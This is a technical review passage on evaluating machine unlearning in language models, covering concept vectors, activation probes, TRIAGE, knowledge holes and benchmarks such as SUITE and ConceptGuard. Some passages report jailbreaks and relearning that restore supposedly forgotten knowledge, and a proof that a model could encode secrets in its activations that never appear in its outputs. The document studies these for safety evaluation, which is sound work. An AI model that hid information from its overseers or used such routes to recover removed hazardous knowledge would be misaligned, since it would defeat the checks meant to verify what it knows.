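| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, enhanced version | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damaging the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and ordinary RMU greatly changed the model's answers about the target concept but barely changed the concept vectors. Hong and colleagues conclude that such methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. But answers about other concepts changed almost as much, so a large part of the effect was general damage to the model rather than suppression of the concept.

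Damaging the concept vector was far more selective, and it altered less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. This is good evidence that the vector matters. The token overlap of 0.058 adds no further evidence, because the researchers had destroyed the vector they were measuring. They had also chosen the vector because damaging it has this selective effect. The model's answers about the concept still matched its old ones fairly well, so other weights must hold some of the knowledge.

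Hong and colleagues therefore treat changing these vectors as a minimum requirement for unlearning. This may be too strict, because a vector that promotes "Harry" and "wand" doesn't by itself encode who Harry's friends are. A model might lose such facts with the vector unchanged, if other weights no longer activate it in the right places.

The researchers also measured how strongly ten of the vectors were active while the model answered questions about their concepts. Unlearning with DPO lowered the average from 2.50 to 1.42. A jailbreak found by automated search raised it to 2.92, but the same kind of jailbreak raised the original model's average about as much, from 2.50 to 4.02, so it doesn't specifically reverse unlearning. A jailbreak in a less widely used language lowered the activations, perhaps because the model uses different vectors in other languages.

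Damaging the vectors made jailbreaks less effective. Llama's answers about the concept under jailbreaks stayed below about 0.05 in similarity to its original answers, while its answers about other concepts scored 0.7 to 0.8. These ten concepts were favourable cases, because the researchers chose vectors that held an unusually large share of the knowledge.

### Reading answers from the activations

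A simple probe is a linear classifier that uses the activations at one layer to predict the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues tested RMU with these probes, and RMU did well at every layer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, the September 2026 paper that introduced PARS, objects to the probes for the same reason it objects to multiple-choice tests, which is that they only choose an answer and don't write one.

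The paper starts with a proof that outputs can hide information. At each step, the model multiplies its final activations, R, by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers to get a score for every token. Suppose that moving R in some direction v raises every score by the same amount. The probabilities of the tokens depend only on the differences between their scores, so they don't change. The model could therefore encode a secret along v without revealing it in any output. In the paper's notation,

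I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

S is the sensitive answer, Z is the token the model produces, and C is the text before it. I is mutual information, and μ_S is the average position along v for each answer. ε measures how unevenly a move along v affects the scores, N(μ_S) measures how widely the answers are spread along v, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about S, however much the activations contain. If N(μ_S) is 15 times τ², for example, the activations contain at least two bits about S, enough to distinguish four equally likely answers.

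This proves that a model could hide information in its activations, but not that unlearned models do. The two inequalities also measure different things, because only the first is conditioned on the question. Activations that only identify the question "What is her garage code?" carry information about the answer in the second sense, because someone with a list of codes could look it up. This would be true even if the model had never trained on her emails.

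The researchers trained a probe at each layer to write complete answers, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested the probes on the other 20%. One question, based on a BBC article, was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes generally recovered more knowledge than appeared in the models' own outputs. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of three methods, at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But RMU was substantially more vulnerable than the other two to probes that generated written answers.

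These results would be more convincing with probes on a model that had never trained on the forget set. A probe for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters and had only about 80 training examples for the news questions, so it could easily learn those answers itself. Testing on other questions prevents simple memorization, but questions about the same author or article may share clues. The model may also have learned an answer elsewhere. John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was news around the world, so a model that had never seen the article might also get the year right. Reference models retrained without the forget set are available for TOFU and MUSE, and probing them would show how much of the apparent leakage is real.

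PARS uses the same kind of probe during unlearning. The developer trains probes to recover the forget set from several layers, and trains the model to make them fail:

minimise L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

L_probe is the average loss of the best probes the developer can train, and β sets how much it counts. In the stag-party example, the layer-28 probe produced only "2 Silicon Valley techies" after PARS. But layer 28 was one of the four layers PARS trained against, so this doesn't show that the year was missing elsewhere.

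On TOFU, PARS made only small gains. It lowered the leakage over 64 sampled answers from 84.3 to 73.7, compared with 75.9 for NPO, and after relearning the two methods leaked the same amount. The paper's introduction claims perfect forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in that leakage, which its table contradicts. PARS had a membership-inference score of −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The researchers count a lower score as better, but a value so far from normal could help an attacker identify the forgotten text. PARS also added about two hours of training and used 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

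### Measuring how far the representations move

Xu and colleagues measured how much unlearning changes a model's activations overall, instead of probing for particular information. They also tested whether the amount of change predicts what relearning can restore. In their terms, ideal forgetting is *irreversible* under relearning but not *catastrophic*, meaning that accuracy on the retain set doesn't collapse.

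Their main summary measure uses principal component analysis (PCA). For each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most across a set of texts. They then calculate how far unlearning moves the average activation along those two directions, and average this distance over the layers. They also check whether the direction of greatest variation has rotated and whether the model still represents the same texts as similar to one another.

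After a single unlearning request, all these measures barely changed, and relearning reversed the small changes. The researchers then gave Yi-6B 100 requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. Accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before these requests. For relearning, they fine-tuned the model on all the forgotten data.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after relearning |
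|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 9.62 | 80.8% | 2.11 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 11.52 | 80.0% | 1.37 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% | 133.20 | 2.1% | 104.58 |

Accuracy collapsed in all three models, but the PCA distance, measured before any fine-tuning, separates the two that recovered from the one that didn't. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its deeper representations intact, whereas large changes in many layers add up. In this table, however, the learning rate predicts recovery equally well. At the highest rate, the distance on the retain set (121.45) was nearly as large as on the forget set, so the change was not specific to the forget set.

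The case that seemed closest to the ideal used WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential parameters. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on part of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. But retain-set accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 55.9%, which is a considerable loss for a method meant to avoid catastrophic forgetting. The researchers call the result only "seemingly irreversible" because this relearning test excluded the forget set, and as little as 10% of that set had restored performance in their main experiments.

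The PCA distance in this case was 11.84, almost the same as the 11.52 for a model in the table that recovered completely. PCA distance therefore predicts reversibility only for a given method and kind of relearning data. Xu and colleagues accept that precise thresholds are hard to define.

### Whether the change is aimed at the target

Neither the PCA distance nor accuracy on the forget set shows whether a method changed how the model processes dangerous virology in particular or biology in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, also from September 2026, tries to measure this with three groups of text. The *forget* group covers what the model should lose. The *adjacent-retain* group covers similar subjects it should keep, such as general biology. The *generic-retain* group is ordinary Wikipedia text.

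For each group C, TRIAGE estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C; θ) = average over x in C of (∂L(x; θ)/∂θᵢ)²

This is an approximation to a quantity called *Fisher information*. It is large if a small change to the weight would greatly change the loss on those texts. Collecting the values for all the measured weights gives a list, F, and TRIAGE compares the lists before and after unlearning:

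shift(C) = 100% × ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ / ‖F(C; θ)‖

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the unlearned one and ‖·‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning changed the 3 to 2.5, the shift would be 0.5/5, or 10%.

TRIAGE puts each unlearned model in one of four classes, checking the conditions in this order:

- *No-op*: all three shifts are below 1.5%.
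- *Globally destructive*: the shift on generic text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
- *Partially localized*: the shift is larger on the forget group than on the adjacent group.
- *Collateral dominant*: the shift on the adjacent group is at least as large as on the forget group.

The researchers chose 0.75 because none of their active WMDP runs had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, rather than deriving it from theory. They also measure changes in the curvature of the loss, but don't use them to assign classes.

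They applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's biology and computer security material. The table shows five of these methods. The last two columns give the fall in multiple-choice accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Method | Class | Shift: forget | Shift: adjacent | Shift: generic | Accuracy lost: forget | Accuracy lost: adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
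| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

RMU was the only one of the 12 methods with a partially localized effect, and it barely qualified because the 95% intervals for its shifts on forget and adjacent text overlap. In the breakdown by subject, the shift on biology was 5.98% for forget text and 6.03% for adjacent text, so the whole difference came from computer security. A separate check on biology gave 5.66% and 4.81%, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain for that subject.

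The researchers also compared each method's internal selectivity (the shift on the forget group minus the shift on the adjacent group) with the same difference in lost accuracy. Across the 12 methods, the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.13), though with so few methods the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.48. The mismatch is clearest for NPO, DPO and two similar cases, which lost more accuracy on the forget group but changed more internally on the adjacent group.

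The researchers leave open whether these internal changes are harmless or whether the multiple-choice questions missed some damage. The questions probably missed a lot, because the researchers also found that after DPO, the model's *perplexity* on adjacent text, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, was about 10²⁸ times as high as before. Such a model can hardly continue a biology paper, even if it still answers most multiple-choice biology questions correctly.

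TRIAGE also helps explain the results of relearning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 forget-set documents, and RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forget group. The no-op models regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. The collapsed models also recovered little, but their large shift on generic text distinguishes them from models that actually resist relearning. Across the models, those with larger shifts on the forget group tended to recover more, so a large internal change does not show that knowledge is gone.

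The same method can fall into different classes depending on the model and the data. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. NPO was collateral dominant on WMDP, but on MUSE's Harry Potter books it shifted the forget group by 13.29% and the adjacent group by only 0.03%. The researchers suggest that the books were easier to separate because the model had learned them during brief fine-tuning, while pretraining had spread the WMDP material widely. The books' adjacent text also shares fewer sensitive weights with the forget group, so changes to the forget group are less likely to affect it.

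### When almost nothing changes

On TOFU, most methods produced shifts close to zero, which could mean success or failure. The model learned about TOFU's invented authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, so a second model that never trained on some of them may differ from it only slightly. A method that reproduced the second model exactly would then achieve data unlearning with only a slight shift, but a method that did nothing would also cause almost no shift. If the developer wanted the model to lose everything it could say about an author, a near-zero shift might mean that it had lost nothing.

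The shift alone can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to look at the model's answers as well. It would also help to measure the shift between TOFU's original model and its retrained reference. If that shift were 0.5%, for example, a method that also produced a 0.5% shift would have changed the model by the right amount, though not necessarily in the right way.

A small shift can also mean that the tool is insensitive to what changed. On Qwen3-32B, a variant of RMU raised perplexity on the forget text about a thousandfold but shifted the forget group by only 0.83%, which counts as a no-op by this measure. ConceptVectors covers only MLP layers, but models may also store facts in attention layers, which pass information between tokens. If one of these tools finds no trace of the garage code, the code may still be somewhere the tool doesn't cover or in a form it can't detect.

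Researchers can't find out how often this happens without knowing where a model stores its knowledge, and nobody knows that for facts learned in pretraining. TRIAGE's measure stays near zero when nothing has changed, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't confirm the locations the measure points to. A better check would use models in which someone has deliberately put knowledge in a known place. In Deeb and Roger's model, the birthdays were certainly still in the first half of the layers after unlearning, so a tool that failed to find them there would be unreliable. Even a tool that found them might miss facts from pretraining, which are probably spread over many more weights.

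## How much other knowledge is lost

A developer can make a model pass every test of forgetting by ruining it. A model with random parameters can't complete the woman's garage code, scores at chance on questions about pathogens, and relearns the subject as slowly as any untrained model, but it can't do anything else either. Tests of forgetting therefore mean little unless the developer also tests what the model still knows.

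A model's general ability is easy to check after unlearning, but its *adjacent knowledge*, which is close in subject to the target but should survive, is much harder to check. If the target is how to misuse a pathogen, adjacent knowledge includes most of virology.

### What an average hides

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on virology from 60% to 25%, the level of random guessing, and changes nothing else. The average over all subjects then falls by 35/57, or about 0.6 points. Researchers usually treat a drop this small as negligible, but a medical student would find the model useless for virology.

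In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found this kind of damage in the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. The model's MMLU accuracy had fallen by only about a point, and its score on a truthfulness test hadn't changed. But it couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry.

### Questions near the target

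*RWKU* (2024), a benchmark for removing knowledge about 200 famous people, directly tests whether the model also loses related knowledge. Besides questions about each person, it has 11,379 questions about neighbouring facts, or about 57 per person. Roughly half are fill-in-the-blank, and the rest are ordinary questions. A separate set, drawn from MMLU and other existing tests, measures general ability.

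It is hard to decide which facts are neighbours. If the target is Stephen King, the name of the director who filmed *The Shining* could be a neighbouring fact or part of the target. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) object that RWKU's neighbours are still loosely connected with the targets, so nobody can be sure that they should survive. For their own benchmark, BLUR, they wrote new questions about subjects unrelated to any of the 200 people. Knowledge of these subjects should clearly survive, but the questions don't cover the closely related facts that unlearning is most likely to damage.

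BLUR also contains prompts that combine a question about the target with an unrelated one, like those Thaker and colleagues used. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the unrelated question that reappears, in order, in the unlearned model's answer. For models unlearned with gradient ascent on RWKU, the share was 0.25 when the unrelated question was asked alone and 0.09 when it was part of a combined prompt. On Harry Potter, the shares were 0.31 and 0.14.

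Unlearning may not have caused all of this drop. Hu and colleagues don't give the original model's score on the combined prompts, and one of their examples suggests that score would fall too. The original model began its answer with a statement about prime numbers and remainders when asked about Euler's theorem alone, but with a quite different statement when the question followed one on norovirus. An unlearned model that behaved exactly like the original would have lost points on this example.

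In their other, cleaner test, they replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set, so an algebra question might offer "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, as an answer. This lowered the RMU model's accuracy from 61.0% to 49.7%, but changed accuracy by less than a point for models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. A single term was evidently often enough to scramble the RMU model's activations.

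### Searching for unexpected losses

An evaluator who writes test questions in advance will find only the damage they thought to test for. Ko and colleagues therefore search for *knowledge holes*. A hole is a sensible question whose answer isn't in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

They search in two ways. For adjacent knowledge, a language model writes harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If the forget set includes an instruction to "mix" two chemicals, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For more distant knowledge, they use reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly, with an extra reward for variety. A third model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many answers received the lowest grade, which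 usually meant that they were incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent questions failed | Questions found by search failed | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

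The original models failed none of the adjacent questions and at most 1% of the others. RMU targeted the WMDP biology material, while the other methods targeted 50 harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons.

The 98.7% is the least informative figure because Ko and colleagues kept only questions that had already drawn the worst possible answers during the search, so nearly all of them were bound to fail again. It shows that such questions exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one. The adjacent questions were not selected for difficulty, so their failure rates are a much better guide to ordinary use near the target. The damage is also consistent with TRIAGE's internal measure, by which NPO changed adjacent text about twice as much as the target.

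The holes were hard to repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. One version repaired the adjacent answers but made 10% of the answers to the harmful prompts harmful again, and the model still failed 65.5% of the questions found by a new search. Another version left fewer new holes but made 90% of the answers to the harmful prompts harmful. They also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. After three rounds, the model failed 91.7% of the questions found by a new search. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that also process images.

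### Forgetting narrowly and retaining broadly

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, trace both kinds of failure to an asymmetry between the facts to be forgotten and the facts to be retained. The first fit on a short list, but the model has to forget them however a question is worded. The second are all other facts, which nobody can list. Forgetting should therefore generalize to new wordings of the same facts and no further, while retention should generalize to everything else. If forgetting generalizes too little, a reworded question can still retrieve the target facts, and if it generalizes too much, it damages the model's knowledge of related facts.

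Their benchmark, SUITE, measures both. It covers the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic they listed 25 facts, and they test each fact with direct, reverse and indirect questions. For example, one fact is that *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The direct question is how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart, and the reverse question is which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The indirect question mentions only the disaster of January 1986. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any of them.

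The retained questions fall into 16 tiers, ordered from most to least closely related to the forgotten topic. The closest tier asks for other facts about the same subject, such as the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, and more distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. Some questions copy the form of a forgotten one, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. Others share only a word with the topic, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.

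Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B with a narrower dataset, which had only direct questions about the disaster and retained questions sorted by subject. After RMU, direct questions brought out only 4% of the facts, but the other questions brought out all of them. Every method also reduced accuracy on the closest tier, from 44% to 16% or less. RMU disrupted the model's answers wherever "Challenger" was capitalized, but had no effect when the word was in lower case.

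With gradient ascent and a retain term, training on SUITE's own, more varied questions cut the share of facts that any question could bring out from 16% to 4%. It also raised accuracy on retained questions from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. Part of the method's apparent weakness was therefore due to a lack of examples near the boundary. But with RMU, questions could still bring out every fact, and with NPO, the model forgot much more but retained slightly less.

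The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the target, even when its response already contains the start of the correct answer. On retained questions, it trains the model to keep the original model's probabilities. It also rescales the forget loss at each step so that neither forgetting nor retention dominates training. The table shows results, in percentages, for Ministral-3-3B after it had unlearned the four topics one after another.

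| Model | Facts still recoverable | Closest tier | All retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 38.7 | 53.1 | 65.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 6.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| NPO | 36.0 | 25.3 | 41.4 | 66.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 29.3 | 50.1 | 64.5 |

After gradient ascent, the model lost more than two-thirds of its correct answers in the tier closest to the target, while its MMLU score rose slightly. JensUn++ preserved the most knowledge near the target, but a ranking by MMLU alone would put it last.

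The forgetting column somewhat favours JensUn++ because a model that refuses to answer never guesses. A model that has forgotten which shuttle broke apart might still guess *Challenger*, and one lucky guess among dozens of questions counts as remembering. Refusal also does not show that the facts have left the parameters, though Peleg and colleagues report that the JensUn++ model recovered the fewest facts after fine-tuning on the retained questions.

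### Keeping the harmless use of a concept

SUITE uses separate sets of facts for what a model should lose and what it should keep. Dangerous knowledge is often harder to divide, because one concept has both harmful and harmless uses. Kale and Harris built the ConceptGuard benchmark from 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts about 68 such concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. They fine-tune a model on both texts in every pair, then try to make it unlearn the harmful ones.

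They score a model's *separation* as the average helpfulness of its answers to harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
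| Trained on harmless texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model nearly as harmless as the two models that never trained on the harmful texts, but it also removed most of the model's helpfulness. RMU left the model more helpful but also more harmful. Training on refusals separated helpful from harmful behavior better than any unlearning method, though Kale and Harris warn that this tests only the model's responses, not its capabilities.

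RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 for Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. But the larger models already separated the two uses better before unlearning. RMU's improvement over the fine-tuned model showed no upward trend, at 0.39, 0.29 and 0.36.

How well a concept separates also depends on the model. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. So a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

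ConceptGuard may make separating harmful from harmless knowledge look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model might tell them apart by style. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

### Who chooses the boundary

After data unlearning, a model should keep whatever neighbouring knowledge it would have if it had been retrained without the deleted data. A model that unlearns the woman's email about warehouse K7 should get worse at her colleagues' memos, as the retrained model would, even though a test like SUITE would count that as collateral damage.

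Concept unlearning requires someone to decide which related knowledge the model should keep. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should still be able to say if Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon.

A forget set can also contain harmless knowledge that a developer wants to keep. When Ko and colleagues tested RMU, they kept only 105 of their first 1,000 harmless questions, because the rest were invalid or the forget set might support an answer to them. They think they discarded so many because the set consists of biology papers, which contain a lot of harmless text. Under their definition, losing that harmless biology isn't a hole, so the test understates the damage for a developer who chose the papers only as examples of dangerous knowledge.

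Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, make the choice explicit. If p₁ is the distribution of unwanted data and p₂ that of wanted data, the distribution p of the edited training data should satisfy

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number α sets how far the edited data must be from the unwanted data, and ε sets how much damage to the wanted data is acceptable.

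For bell curves of equal width, Allouah and colleagues calculate the least damage that a given amount of removal requires:

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², when α is at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart. The divergence between them is 2, so a developer who wants α = 2 can train on only the wanted data, with ε = 0. If the centres are only 0.5 apart, the divergence is 0.125, and α = 2 requires ε to rise to 1.125, because the edited curve has to move well past the wanted data to get far enough from the unwanted data.

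A model trained only on the data a developer wants to keep shows how much can be removed without losing other knowledge. ConceptGuard's model trained on harmless texts is one such reference. Making a model forget more than this can only damage knowledge the developer wants to keep.

The definition limits what a model trained on the edited data can do, but perhaps only weakly. It guarantees a higher loss on unwanted questions only to the extent that the unwanted data and the edited data give different answers to the same questions. If they differ only in which questions they contain, the guaranteed increase is zero. This could easily happen in chemistry, where dangerous reactions follow the same rules as safe ones.

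Allouah and colleagues tested the idea on small classifiers, not language models, and retrained them after each deletion. To halve one classifier's accuracy on cat pictures, they had to delete 50% of those pictures if they chose the most distinctive ones, or 80% if they chose at random. Accuracy on the other nine categories stayed at about 82%. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) extends the definition using hypothesis tests.

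### Can the target always be separated from its neighbours?

Some evidence suggests that a good enough method could always remove the target without damaging the knowledge near it. Better training examples reduced the damage in SUITE, and NSRU did little harm to the subjects closest to biology. Knowing the year of *Challenger*'s first flight doesn't help anyone work out how the shuttle broke apart, so a model should in principle be able to keep one fact and lose the other.

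When the facts to be kept imply the target, though, even the most precise method has to remove some of them too. This is true of the invented family that Wu and colleagues used.

Unlearning cannot remove a harmful use of a fact and keep a harmless one, because both need the same fact. Filtering a whole concept out of the training data removes its wanted uses for the same reason. For example, one question in BLUR asks why a cloned piece of norovirus produces unexpected fragments when an enzyme cuts it. A vaccine researcher may need the answer as much as an attacker does, and removing it from the model's parameters takes it away from both.
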